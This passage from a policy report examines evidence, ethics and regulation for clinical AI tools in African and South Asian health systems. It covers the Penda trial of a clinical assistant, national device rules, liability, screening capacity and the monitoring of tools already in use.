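Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with the outcome in the two groups. The Penda trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which takes about 2,300 patients per group. The investigators multiplied this by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and allowed for losing 10% of patients. That gives about 7,700 patients in total, and they aimed for 9,000.

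Expecting failures to halve was optimistic. Hospital admission or death, the outcomes that matter most, happened to 17 patients (about 0.4%) without the assistant and 14 (about 0.3%) with it. With the same allowances, a trial would need about 135,000 patients to detect a 30% fall in these outcomes. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, estimates about 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

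The trial could also have missed rare deaths caused by the assistant. If bad advice killed one patient in 2,000, about two of the 4,693 patients seen with the assistant would have died from it, and nobody could have told those deaths apart from the others. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean 200 deaths. The trial found no sign of such harm, and its reviewers judged that the assistant had caused none of the serious events. But Agweyu and colleagues are right that the trial does not establish that the assistant is as safe as ordinary care.

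### Other clinics and newer models

Penda is an unusually good place to test an assistant. It has had electronic records since 2017 and regularly audits its clinicians. An earlier system of automatic reminders helped raise Penda's adherence to guidelines from 40%, the national level, to over 90%. Its patients include many people from informal settlements, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, but its clinics are private and in or near Nairobi.

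A rural public clinic may keep paper records and have nobody to coach staff, so its results would probably resemble those of Penda's own practice month, when treatment errors hardly fell. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the assistant might do more good where care is worse, because there is more to improve. That is possible, but in Kano the model's advice barely improved the health workers' plans, even though they left plenty of room for improvement. A ministry should treat the Penda trial as a reason to test an assistant in its own clinics, and expect to spend more on training and equipment than on the model, which cost four cents per patient.

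The trial used GPT-4o, and much stronger models have come out since. A newer model would probably give less unsafe advice and fewer needless warnings, so clinicians might pay more attention to the rest. It would not help when a clinician skips the examination, a drug is unavailable or the illness would go away on its own. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their model in Kano the symptoms that doctors had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Before switching models, a clinic should repeat the supervised pilot, which takes weeks. It need not repeat the whole trial if staff use the new version in the same way.

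### What the control group is owed

Unlike the women who got a placebo in the HIV trials, patients seen without Penda's assistant were not missing a proven treatment. They were still owed care at least as good as they would have had without the trial. But the trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after Penda's rollout ended, so some clinical officers in the control group may have just lost a tool they had been using. Taking it away would have been hard to defend if the rollout had shown that patients recovered better, but it had shown only that the notes were better.

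The rollout raised a harder problem because Penda also ran the assistant for clinicians who could not see its warnings, to compare the groups. One of these clinicians saw a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who later died. The assistant had produced several red warnings to check the heart and lungs more closely, but the clinician could not see them. In the group whose clinicians could see the warnings, an infant with low oxygen also died, after red warnings that the clinician may not have seen.

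Researchers need not show clinicians every warning the tool produces. In the control group, about 40% of visits ended with a red warning, far more than anyone could check by hand, and many of the warnings were mistaken or minor. Showing them all to the clinicians would have ended the comparison. Researchers should instead agree on a short list of danger signs before the study begins, such as low oxygen or chest pain with a rapid pulse, and have the record system show these to every clinician in both groups. A simple rule can do this without AI. Showing these signs slightly reduces the difference the study can measure, but that is an acceptable drawback.

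A control group should also benefit from the tests a study needs anyway. In Kano, every patient saw a doctor, and the study offered extra laboratory tests to people with certain symptoms and followed up any result that needed action. SPEC-AI Nigeria did less for its control group. If heart weakness was as common in that group as among the screened women, about 24 of the 608 had it when they joined, and their doctors had found 11. Scanning everyone would have found most of the others, but it would have removed the difference the trial set out to measure. A study like this should offer the control group a free scan within weeks of joining, once researchers have recorded what usual care found. The end of an 18-month study is late for women with a condition that can kill within months.

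### When uncertainty justifies a trial

Equipoise, which Angell demanded of the HIV trials, requires only that informed clinicians could reasonably disagree. The investigators need not be undecided themselves, since few people build a tool they expect to fail. Before the Penda trial, a supporter could point to fewer errors in the notes, while a sceptic could reply that patients seemed no better off. Users' enthusiasm does not resolve this kind of disagreement. In Penda's survey, all the clinicians who answered said the assistant improved their care, and the health workers in Kano were nearly as positive about advice that the doctors on site found of little use.

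A local retest may leave little doubt that tuberculosis software detects more cases than an overworked clinician. But it remains uncertain how many more people start treatment when clinics use the software, and that uncertainty is enough to justify comparing districts that have it with districts still waiting for it.

A ministry can also introduce a tool everywhere in steps, with the order of the clinics decided by lot. Forty clinics might start in four groups of ten, two months apart, so that each clinic provides a comparison before it gets the tool. Ethics committees often like this design because no clinic is left out permanently, but that is a weak reason if the tool's value is really uncertain. Seasonal changes can also distort the results. More clinics have the tool in the later months, so a malaria season at that point could make it look harmful. The design is best justified when staff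 can train only ten clinics at a time, because drawing lots is then a fair way to decide who goes first. The ministry should still be prepared to halt the rollout after the second group if the results are bad.

A trial also has to be large enough to answer its question. Otherwise patients give their time and take some risk, and nobody learns much. An independent safety board should review the data early, as one did at Penda after the first 1,000 patients, and have the power to recommend stopping the trial.

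### When a null result should stop a rollout

"No significant difference" can mean that the tool does nothing, or that the trial was too small to detect an effect. To help tell which, a ministry should decide in advance the smallest benefit worth paying for, perhaps three fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and compare it with the trial's range of plausible effects.

If the range ran from two fewer failures to two more, the ministry should stop, because even the largest plausible benefit would be too small. If it ran from one more to eight more, the ministry should also switch the tool off where it is already in use. Penda's range, from 13 fewer to one more, includes both benefits well worth having and no effect. It doesn't support a national rollout, but it also doesn't give Penda a strong reason to give up the assistant. The assistant is cheap at Penda, and its use was associated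 with slightly lower spending on antibiotics, about 15 cents per patient. Elsewhere, a ministry would have to buy computers and connections first.

A null result does not justify cutting staff either. The trial tested an assistant working alongside clinical officers under Penda's usual supervision, so it does not show that a clinic could drop that supervision and rely on the assistant.

In *Michigan Public*'s report, Mateen says he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026) had warned a few months earlier against "premature celebration". Both Mateen and Okumu could get much of what they want if the expansion were a trial. A few networks of Penda's size could enrol 139,000 patients within a year, even if many declined to take part. New clinics could receive the tool in random order,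 and all of them could record hospital admissions and deaths in the same way. A study of that size would probably show a benefit if the tool prevents one serious event in every thousand visits, and the ministries would find out if it causes that many before it reached the rest of their clinics.

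## Who must approve the tool, and what the rules require

A ministry can insist on a local retest or trial before it buys a tool, but the law mostly would not make the company provide local evidence unprompted. WHO, the European Union, South Africa, Kenya, Rwanda and India all have relevant rules or guidance. None of them flatly requires every company to measure its tool's accuracy on a country's own patients before anyone there uses it. Kenya's regulator comes closest, but it wants developers to train their tools on Kenyan data, which is different from testing them.

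### What the texts require

WHO has issued three general guidance documents on AI in health. The first, from 2021, sets out six ethical principles, including protecting patients' autonomy and ensuring equity; *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* (Zhou and Gattinger, 2024) lists all six. The second, from 2023, covers regulation and recommends testing a tool on outside data that represent the people and places it is meant for. The third, from 2024, covers large multimodal models, which work with text and images, and advises governments to have an agency assess those meant for health care. All three are advisory, so they bind companies only where a country has adopted them into its own rules.

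Prequalification is a stricter process in which WHO reviews a product's quality and safety if the company applies. United Nations agencies and many poorer countries use the results to decide what to buy. According to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, the programme began accepting tuberculosis X-ray software as a pilot in 2026, but only products that have already passed WHO's separate policy assessment.

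WHO's 2024 draft specification sets out what such software would have to show. The test images must come from at least two of WHO's six world regions and be relevant to conditions in low- and middle-income countries. For software meant to screen a general population where 2% have tuberculosis, a company should test more than 15,350 people, including about 307 cases. That is over twice the 139 cases a district needs for its own retest. But a company with results from Europe and East Asia would meet the two-region minimum, and might have no African patients. The draft also compares the software with a panel of at least three radiologists, whom the district does not have. It leaves ministries to decide whether the software benefits patients in a particular health service.

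The European Union's AI Act has the most direct wording. Under *Article 10*, the data behind a high-risk system must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the company intends people to use the system, but only as far as the system's purpose requires. Under *Article 42*, a system trained and tested on data from that setting is presumed to comply, so local data are the easy way to meet the requirement but not the only one.

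Article 10 of the EU AI Act will not help patients outside Europe much. A company that names European hospitals as the intended setting has no duty under it to use data that suit hospitals in Malawi. The duty has also been delayed for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, from August 2026 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Models already on sale by then can stay on sale without meeting it, as long as their design does not change significantly. A tool may therefore carry a European mark in 2029 even though nobody has checked its data against Article 10. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that a pending revision of European device law could make the device rules, rather than the AI Act, the main framework for medical AI.

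In September 2025, South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, published *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices*. It requires companies to address whether a tool trained abroad performs equally well on local people, justify any gap in the data, and reduce the risk, for instance through the label or through duties after sale. A company could probably comply by admitting that it has no South African results, printing a warning and promising to monitor the tool.

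Enforcement is limited because SAHPRA had not begun registering individual devices when it published these requirements. It licenses the companies that import or make devices, and they list their products. The legal power to do more has existed since 2017, when a 2015 amendment came into force, according to Spotlight's *Medical devices aren’t regulated in SA, but that is set to change* (2025).

Reports differ on whether Kenya's rules are final. The Star (2026) reported in April that the Pharmacy and Poisons Board had published a guideline requiring makers to prove that medical software is safe and accurate before it enters the market. The board's head of devices, Paulyne Wairimu, told the newspaper that AI tools need data "trained on the Kenyan population". But Ouma (2026), in *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software*, called the same guidance a draft that month. Ngugi (2026),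 in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*, reported in May that the board was still drafting rules for AI tools. A company planning to sell in Kenya should ask the board which text is in force.

A requirement to train on Kenyan data also regulates training when it should regulate testing. A developer could add 500 Kenyan X-rays to a million foreign ones and never check whether the tool works better in Kenya, while a tool trained without any Kenyan X-rays might work well there. Patients need to know how the finished tool performs on people like them, which only a test can show.

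Rwanda has the most detailed rules of the African countries covered here. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025), in force since 11 December 2025, require companies to show that their data represent the intended population. Companies must also test the tool on machines and patient groups that were not in its training data. Two assessors review each file. Because the guidelines do not mention Rwandan patients specifically, assessors could accept or reject a file with no East African patients in it, depending on how strict they are.

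India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017, which now cover software, contain a test that few other countries have. A company importing a device unlike any already on the Indian market normally needs a clinical study. The regulator can waive the study if the device has been on sale for two years in a country such as the United States or Japan, but only if there is no reason, even a theoretical one, to expect it to behave differently in Indians. There is nearly always such a reason for medical AI. Most AI tools aren't subject to this test, though, because they resemble something already on sale in India.

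| Rule | Status | Does it require local evidence? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance of 2021, 2023 and 2024 | Advisory | Recommends tests on people like the intended patients | Nobody, unless a country adopts it |
| WHO prequalification, tuberculosis software | 2024 draft, pilot since 2026; voluntary for companies | Data from two world regions, relevant to poorer countries | WHO |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Binding; for medical devices from August 2028 | Data must fit the intended setting, as far as the purpose requires | European certifiers and regulators |
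| South Africa, 2025 | Regulator's requirements; product registration not begun | Companies must address local performance but may justify gaps | SAHPRA, mainly by licensing importers |
| Kenya, 2026 | Reported as published and as a draft | Regulator wants training on Kenyan data | Pharmacy and Poisons Board |
| Rwanda, 2025 | Conditions for registration | Data must represent the intended population | Rwanda FDA |
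| India, 2017 | Binding | A clinical study for new kinds of device, with a waiver for some foreign-approved ones | Central drugs regulator |

All these rules depend on what the manufacturer says its product is for. South African law, for example, counts software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The maker of a general chatbot can say it isn't intended for medical use, and a clinical officer who types a patient's symptoms into it is then using a product that no device regulator has examined.

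The stated purpose also affects how closely Rwanda reviews the software. Its guidelines sort software into four categories, from I (least risky) to IV. Software that diagnoses a serious disease is in category III, software that "drives" its management is in II, and software that only "informs" the clinician is in I. X-ray software for tuberculosis would probably be in II or III, even though a laboratory test follows it. An assistant that comments on a clinician's plan can lead straight to treatment, yet it could be in I. The category reflects how much weight the clinician is supposed to give the advice, but the Penda and Kano studies suggest that clinicians are poor at telling good advice from bad.

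### Foreign approval as a passport

Most small regulators use another regulator's decision in place of their own full review of a foreign tool, a practice called reliance. Rwanda offers a shorter review for software approved by WHO or by any member of an international forum of device regulators, such as the United States, Britain, Canada or Japan. In South Africa, a company with a higher-risk AI tool must show approval from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, or WHO prequalification.

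The main reason for relying on another regulator's approval is a shortage of staff. If two assessors each spent two weeks on every one of the 1,357 AI devices that the United States had authorised by December 2025, a small regulator would need about 118 years of staff time. Much of that work would repeat checks whose results don't depend on where the patients live, such as whether the company tracks its software versions, handles complaints properly and protects the program against hackers. Muchangi (2025) notes that WHO encourages reliance for this reason.

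An American or European approval is limited evidence that a device will work in clinics elsewhere. Most AI devices reach the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. In Europe, private certifiers called notified bodies check the company's file for all but the least risky devices, and the company then adds the CE mark. Either review can include good evidence of accuracy, but only for the patients and equipment for which the company sought approval. Zhou and Gattinger point out that relying on these decisions assumes that their criteria suit poorer countries, which may not be true.

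The approved use may also differ from the local one. *Legal and ethical principles governing the use of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Sihlahla, Donnelly and colleagues, 2023) discusses Transpara, a program for breast X-rays that American regulators approved as an aid for doctors who read the images themselves. If a South African hospital used it where nobody else reads the images, the American approval would not cover that use. WHO's draft specification excludes tools that only assist a trained reader. A district without a radiologist should check the approved use before any other part of the approval.

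A tool approved in ten countries may have had only one real review, based on patients in a single place such as Ohio, if each later regulator relied on an earlier approval. The reviewer can ask each regulator whether it looked at any data of its own.

Relying on foreign approvals can weaken a country's own rules. Under the five-year health agreement between Kenya and the United States, Kenya is to accept American authorisations of some medical products by December 2026. Muchangi's report lists diagnostics among them but does not mention AI. If the two governments read "diagnostics" to include X-ray software, a tool tested only on Americans could enter Kenya while the Kenyan regulator is telling developers to use Kenyan data. Kenya already speeds up registration for products with American or European approval, according to the trade publisher World Health Expo's *Kenya medical equipment import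 guide for PPB distribution licensing*. The guide calls registration only the first step, but the other steps it describes, a distribution licence and an import certificate, do not measure accuracy.

In Rwanda, a company using the shorter route must demonstrate "local public health relevance". It could probably do so by pointing out that tuberculosis is a problem there, which would show that the country needs such a tool but not that this one works there.

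South Africa's rule can have the odd effect of favoring foreign developers over local ones. If a team in Durban builds an X-ray program, tests it on 5,000 South Africans, and SAHPRA puts it in one of the two highest risk classes, the team needs a foreign approval or WHO prequalification before it can sell the program at home. A foreign company with an American approval already meets that requirement, even if it tested its program on no South African patients. SAHPRA keeps the right to ask for more evidence "to ensure local suitability", and could use it to reduce this disparity.

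A regulator gets the most from reliance by accepting the foreign review for the code, the security and the company's quality control, and focusing its few assessors on local patients, local machines and the threshold. Rwanda and South Africa could do this without a new law, because both regulators have reserved the power to ask for more data.

### Pilots that nobody reviews

Ethics committees review research and regulators license products, but some uses of a new tool go through neither. Suppose the company lends its software to ten clinics free for six months, and the ministry calls this a pilot. Nobody has written a study protocol, so the ethics committee never sees it. The company is not selling anything, so it may argue that it does not need a licence yet. At 30 patients a day in each clinic, the pilot would include about 39,000 people, more than four times as many as the Penda trial.

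In Rwanda, a company running a formal trial needs clearance from the national ethics committee, consent forms in English, French and Kinyarwanda, an entry in a public registry and local insurance for the participants. The guidelines list none of these requirements for routine use. Leaving them out would be reasonable if registration always followed a good local study, but a tool on the shorter route may be registered without one.

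Whether the rules cover a free tool can depend on their wording. Rwanda's guidelines cover software "intended to be placed on the Rwandan market", which leaves some doubt about a free loan. South Africa requires authorisation before a tool is available for use, whether or not anybody pays. SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* also covers devices imported as donations or for appraisal. A donor who brings software into South Africa for a trial period is therefore subject to regulation, at least formally.

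Ethics review depends on whether a pilot counts as research, and the people running it can avoid review by saying that it does not. Review should depend instead on whether anyone has tested the tool on similar patients. If nobody has, the clinics are testing it on their own patients, and an ethics committee should review the plan even if it isn't called research.

Committees in poorer countries are often overloaded, and few have members who understand software. A full review of every pilot would delay harmless ones. But a committee doesn't have to judge the algorithm. It could ask, on a two-page form, what care patients would otherwise get, who follows up the people flagged, what result would stop the pilot, and where the findings will be published. The chair could clear a silent run in a few days, because it doesn't change anybody's care.

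### Telling patients and asking communities

Disclosure means telling patients that software is involved in their care, and consent means that they can also refuse it. Sihlahla and colleagues argue that South African law requires both when AI reads an image, because the software is one of the diagnostic procedures that a doctor must explain. The doctor need not explain how the algorithm works, which is often impossible, but must explain in plain words what the program is for, its material risks and the alternatives.

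For a tool from abroad, the lack of local testing is a material risk. A nurse could say, "A computer program will look at your X-ray first. It was tested in other countries, and we are still checking how well it works here. If you prefer, the clinical officer will read it alone." Few busy clinics would want to add these fifteen seconds for every patient, but a notice in the waiting room is not an equal substitute where many patients cannot read it.

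How much choice patients get should depend on what the software does. Patients in a trial normally have to give full consent. For screening software followed by a laboratory test, telling patients and letting them opt out seems enough. An assistant that only the clinician sees is a harder case. The clinician remains responsible for the decision, as when using a textbook, which does not require patient consent, but the assistant can send the patient's details to a company's server. Under South Africa's privacy law, patients should be told when their health information is collected, and their consent is generally required. Kenya's guideline also covers patient consent and data protection.

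Patient consent cannot make up for missing evidence. A patient cannot judge whether the tool's 80% specificity will hold on the district's X-ray machine. Someone who agrees because the only alternative is a ten-day wait for a reading has not endorsed the ministry's decision to skip testing the tool there.

Communities can answer some questions that individual patients cannot. The Global Forum on Bioethics in Research, which brings together ethicists, researchers and officials from many countries, devoted its 2022 meeting in Cape Town to AI in global health research. It singled out four issues: whether AI is an appropriate answer to the problem, whether a tool that works in one setting will work in another, who is accountable for its results, and individual consent. Companies are least likely to raise the first. Villagers might prefer a weekly visit from a nurse to a van with an X-ray machine,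 and a ministry will only learn this if it asks them before signing a contract.

Consultation should also cover the practical effects of a false alarm. In a small village, everybody may notice a tuberculosis nurse visiting someone's house, and that person may lose work even if the sputum test is negative. Residents can say whether they would rather collect results at the clinic, and how many wasted journeys they would accept for each case found. A meeting with the chief and a few elders is weak evidence of what women or migrant workers think, so the ministry should speak to those groups separately. Each person still has the right to refuse, even if the community approves.

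### Who pays when the software is wrong

Suppose the software gives a woman with tuberculosis a low score and the clinical officer sends her home. By the time she returns four months later, she has infected two of her children. She could blame at least four parties.

The clinical officer made the decision. Courts usually ask whether a professional acted as a reasonable colleague would have. The officer could not read the film well, so trusting a program that the ministry supplied was probably reasonable. If the patient had coughed for weeks and national rules required a sputum test, skipping it was probably negligent.

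The hospital or ministry chose the software and may also have chosen the threshold. Most contracts give these choices too little weight. The Manila programme found more cases by setting the threshold below the manufacturer's. A ministry that raises the threshold to save on laboratory tests will miss people whom the manufacturer's setting would have flagged. The company can then blame the customer, as it can if a clinic uses the software on a scanned film when the instructions specify a digital one.

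The company that built the software may be in another country, and its contract may limit what it pays. The local importer is easier to sue but may have few assets. Sihlahla and colleagues add that the patient may be unable to show why the program gave a low score, because nobody can reconstruct how some of these systems reach their results. They call for reform of South Africa's liability rules. Zhou and Gattinger describe the law on medical AI as unsettled and favour placing liability on whoever can best reduce the harm.

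Under that principle, the company should answer for defects in the program and for undisclosed gaps in its testing. The ministry should answer for using the software on people it was never tested on, and the clinician for ignoring an obvious danger sign. This gives each of them a reason to do the part that only they can do. But the patient would have to work out which of the three had failed.

A simpler arrangement could build on the insurance that Rwanda requires for trial participants. The guidelines require a local policy to cover a woman harmed by the software in a trial, but not one harmed by the same software in routine care. A ministry could write that cover into the contract, or pay a small sum for each X-ray into a fund that compensates patients without requiring proof of fault. COVAX, the scheme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, set up a no-fault fund for serious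 side effects. Proving that software caused a late diagnosis would be harder than linking a reaction to an injection, so the fund would need a rule of thumb, such as paying whenever a flagged result would have led to a test.

The contract should also require the company to name a representative in the country who can be sued there, and to record each score with the software version and threshold in use. Without those records, nobody could show what happened, and the clinical officer would be the easiest person to blame.

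### Should local evidence be compulsory?

The case for a strict rule is that, without one, a company that tests its tool locally is at a disadvantage. The test costs money, and the results may lose the company the sale. If the ministry buys on price, a competitor that skipped the test wins. A rule that binds every seller removes this disadvantage. It also helps a health minister refuse free software from an important donor, because the minister can say that the law does not allow it yet. And it puts the burden of proof on the party with the money and expertise to produce the evidence.

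The case against requiring a full local retest is strongest for the smallest countries. For tuberculosis software, a retest costs about $90,000 in laboratory tests alone. At $7,500 per X-ray unit for three years, a country that needs 200 units would bring the company $1.5 million, and the laboratory tests would cost 6% of that. A country that needs 20 units would bring in $150,000, and the tests would cost 60% of it. Many companies would not apply there. Patients in that country would keep their current care and, if the software works, would be worse off than without the rule.

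Fifty countries that each demanded their own study would also spend about $4.5 million to answer much the same question fifty times. Kenya's new requirements could already raise costs and lengthen delays for small start-ups, according to The Star. Many African tools are likely to come from small companies.

Much of the conflict goes away if the rule defines "local" by similarity instead of nationality, because borders are a poor guide to whether a tool will work. Lesotho could perhaps use the same threshold as South Africa for tuberculosis software. X-rays from a private hospital in Nairobi would count as Kenyan data, but they might reveal little about how well a tool would work in a rural Turkana clinic with an older machine. A regulator could accept results from any place with similar patients, equipment and staff, and require the company to explain how they are similar. Neighbouring countries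 could then share one study. Rwanda's application form already asks whether other members of the East African Community have authorised the product.

The rule could also depend on what happens after the software gives its answer. Where a laboratory test always follows, a regulator could grant a licence for one year and cancel it if local results do not arrive by then. That would let the small country start now and give the company some income to pay for the study. Where clinicians act on the advice directly, as with an assistant that recommends drugs, the local evidence should come first. Regulators find it hard to withdraw something that clinics have come to depend on, so a provisional licence should include an end date from the start. The company would then have to apply to continue, and the regulator would not have to act to stop it.

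## After the tool is in use: treatment, monitoring and withdrawal

A licence for the software doesn't settle what happens to the people it flags. Anyone who screens people who didn't ask for a test takes on some duty to act on the result. The usual standard dates from 1968, when WHO published a report on screening by James Wilson, a British health official, and Gunner Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. Their criteria include an accepted treatment for the disease, facilities to diagnose and treat it, an agreed policy on whom to treat, and a cost in proportion to the rest of medical spending.

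In *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age*, Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues collected more than 50 later lists of criteria, most of which overlap with Wilson and Jungner's 1968 list. They also report complaints that such criteria are vague and hard to apply consistently. For a rural district, the vaguest requirement is that facilities should be "available", since a hospital with an eye-treatment laser 200 kilometres away would arguably count.

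### Screening for what nobody can treat

Screening may have some benefits even where no treatment exists, but clinics may be able to get them without screening everyone. A woman who learns that diabetes is damaging her eyes may control her blood sugar better, but staff can give the advice about blood sugar to everyone with diabetes, without a photograph. A count of untreated patients may persuade a finance ministry to buy a laser, but a survey of a few hundred people would provide that count. With so few people, the survey's budget could also cover treatment elsewhere for those with serious disease.

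Screening whole villages for an untreatable illness is therefore very hard to justify, unless treatment is due to arrive soon and the disease progresses slowly. But a patient who comes to the clinic with failing sight has asked a question, and so has a claim to an honest answer.

Even where treatment exists, few people may reach it. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes eye screening with AI in two districts of Punjab, India. Of 390 people with diabetes aged 60 or over, the programme referred 159 to hospital because of eye damage or unreadable photographs. A month later, 23 of them (14.5%) had gone. In interviews, people who had not gone said they knew little about the disease and had trouble with the journey and the cost.

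The programme ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health facilities closed and officials told people to avoid hospitals, so attendance was probably lower than the 14.5% would have been in a normal year. A month is also a short follow-up. In an American study in the review by Leigh and colleagues, attendance rose from 33% after three months to 55% after twelve. Still, the Punjab figures show how little a programme can achieve. Chauhan and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.3% of older Indians with diabetes have sight-threatening damage. At that rate, about nine of the 390 had it, and if they attended as often as everyone else, only one or two saw a specialist.

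Across the six studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, between 36% and 89% of people referred after AI screening attended. Attendance averaged 24 percentage points higher than in the comparison groups, but the reviewers rate the evidence as low certainty. In two of the American studies, the comparison group was everyone with diabetes whom the clinic had told to get an eye examination, and those people had less reason to go than somebody with a bad result. Because the studies measured attendance among people referred, the gain per person screened is much smaller than the one extra completed referral for every four patients screened that Leigh and colleagues describe.

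Some of the programmes also phoned patients to book the appointment or sent text reminders, which any clinic could do without AI. Clinics should check which patients do not attend. In the Rwandan trial, men, older people and rural residents were more likely to attend, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*.

Screening also finds diseases other than the one it targets. At a South African health centre that used AI alongside an optometrist, the optometrist referred 79 people to an eye specialist. *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* gives outcomes for only 25 of them. Seven had diabetic eye damage, seven had cataracts and 11 had glaucoma. A ministry that plans only for laser treatment would have no treatment for most of these 25 patients.

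Treatment capacity should therefore determine how many people are screened. Suppose the eye hospital can treat 20 new patients a month, 5% of the people screened need treatment, and half of those attend. The programme can then screen 800 people a month without creating a queue. If reminders raise attendance to 80%, it can screen only 500 unless the hospital expands.

### What researchers owe when a study ends

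The World Medical Association's current Declaration of Helsinki requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial starts, continued access for all participants "who still need an intervention identified as beneficial and reasonably safe". The researchers, the health system or the government can provide this access. Only an ethics committee can approve an exception, and participants must hear about the arrangements before they consent.

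The rule suits drugs better than software. A patient on an HIV drug needs it every day, but a woman whose X-ray the software has already read needs tuberculosis treatment, not another reading. The rule may not cover an assistant for clinicians. The Penda trial did not show that its assistant improved patients' outcomes, so a sponsor could argue that nobody had identified it as beneficial.

The "reasonable availability" rule extends the duty from participants to their community. Wendler and Shah (2017), in *Fair Benefits and Its Critics*, trace its prominence to the 1993 CIOMS guidelines. Under the 2016 version, sponsors are to make every effort to provide a successful product to the population that hosted the research. Wendler and Shah object that this gives the hosts nothing when a trial fails, as perhaps most do. Under this rule, a district could supply 5,000 X-rays for a program that never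 works and be owed nothing.

The "fair benefits" approach grew out of a 2001 workshop in Malawi. It requires research to address local health needs, but the hosts can receive any kind of benefit, such as an X-ray machine or trained staff. The amount should reflect the risks they took and how much others gained. Local people should help decide it, and a body such as WHO should keep a public record of past agreements so that hosts can see what other hosts received.

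Critics reply that this leaves "fair" undefined and lets sponsors make poor communities compete by accepting less. Suppose a trial is worth $1 million to a company and costs the host district $50,000. If ten districts want it, each has a reason to underbid the others until the winner gets little more than its costs. London (2005), in *Justice and the Human Development Approach to International Research*, objects more broadly that the debate has avoided social justice by concentrating on narrower practical questions. London wants to judge research partly by its connection to the social conditions that make people ill.

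Wendler and Shah answer that the fair benefits approach was meant only to make individual trials fair, and that correcting historical injustice one trial at a time would be inefficient. They accept that it needs refinement but think no alternative is better. Lie, whose talk in Malawi began the approach, later took the criticisms seriously in *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited*, but still held that research can help a country without guaranteeing it a product.

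For medical AI, it makes sense to combine the two rules. A company gains data and a test record even if its product fails, so the district should get something whatever the result. If the product succeeds, the company can hardly cite the cost of supplying it as a reason not to.

### When the supplier leaves, raises the price or changes the model

All these rules govern research, so a company that sold or lent its software without a study has no formal duty under them. But the reasons behind them still apply, because the clinics have come to depend on the tool.

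If a donor's three-year grant ends, the Helsinki rule would require the donor to look after the people already screened, including those still waiting for a sputum test. Reasonable availability would require it to keep the software affordable for the ministry, though a licence is of little use if the grant also paid for the laboratory tests. Under fair benefits, the donor could justifiably leave if the trained staff and equipment it left behind were a fair return, which depends heavily on how well the district negotiated. The CIOMS guidelines sensibly add that the duty to participants is stronger when they would lose something important and have no alternative.

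If a district stops sending films to the capital when the software arrives, its patients will be worse off than before the project once the donor leaves. Continuing to send 20 films a month would keep the referral route open and let the district check the software against the radiologist's readings.

A ministry can resist a price rise more easily if it can switch to another product. Forty X-ray units cost $300,000 for three years at the prices quoted earlier, and a new threshold study would cost about $90,000 in laboratory tests. The company could therefore add almost $90,000 to the bill before switching became cheaper. But a ministry that kept the films and laboratory results from its first study can run a rival's software on them for very little money, so the company loses most of its ability to raise the price.

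None of the rules covers what happens when a company changes the model. Only the version that did well in the trial was identified as beneficial, but the company could supply a different one and claim to have kept its promise of continued access. The promise should therefore name the version. If a language model runs on the company's computers, the contract could require twelve months' notice before the company retires a version. A ministry could also choose an open-weight model, whose files it can download and keep, but it would then need staff and computers to run it.

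### Monitoring with few confirmed diagnoses

A medical AI tool can get worse after it has passed its tests, though health services often assume it will go on working. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites research on models that predicted hospital deaths in Maryland, which stayed useful for more than a year and then gradually got worse. Seven models for kidney injury still ranked patients well after nine years, but their predicted risks had drifted from patients' actual outcomes. Checking only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed this.

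Marey and colleagues mention a proposal to revalidate tools every three months. Few clinics could do this on their own. A clinic that screens 500 people a month, 2% of whom have tuberculosis, would see 30 cases in three months. Even if it tested everyone it screened, it could estimate the software's sensitivity only to within about 11 percentage points. Clinics need to pool their results and, between full checks, monitor signals that are easier to collect.

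The most informative check, as in the silent run, is to test some of the people the software did not flag. Suppose forty clinics together screen 40,000 people a month, and the software misses 80 cases among the 31,440 people it clears. Testing 1,000 of them at random would find two or three cases. But if 60 of the missed cases are among the 4,000 people who scored just below the threshold, testing 900 of that group and 100 of the others would find about 14 for the same money. The ministry then has to weight the results, counting each person in the first group as about four people and each in the second as about 270. But 100 tests are too few to reveal a new fault that gives very low scores to ill people, so the ministry should occasionally reverse the proportions.

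A clerk can also compare the tuberculosis register with the software's records every few months to find patients whom the software cleared but another clinic later diagnosed. This costs almost nothing, but it misses anyone still undiagnosed.

Assistants that give advice need a different check, because no laboratory test shows whether the advice was good. The share of warnings that clinicians override is ambiguous, since it may rise because the advice has got worse or because staff are tired. Each month, a physician from outside the clinic could read 20 warnings that clinicians overrode and 20 that they followed. The followed warnings matter as much as the overridden ones, because bad advice does harm only when somebody follows it. If 7.8% of the advice is harmful, as in the review of Penda's first assistant, a sample of 20 would contain no harmful advice about one month in five, so clinics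 should pool these results too.

The physician should preferably be local, because if a donor's expert does all the checking, it will probably stop when the grant ends. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Wong, 2026) reports interviews with 21 AI researchers and developers in 13 countries, some of whom described a shortage of local people trained to oversee AI and too much reliance on foreign experts. Most of the interviewees were found through one Canadian funder, and they build AI for a living, so the study provides little evidence of how clinics see the problem.

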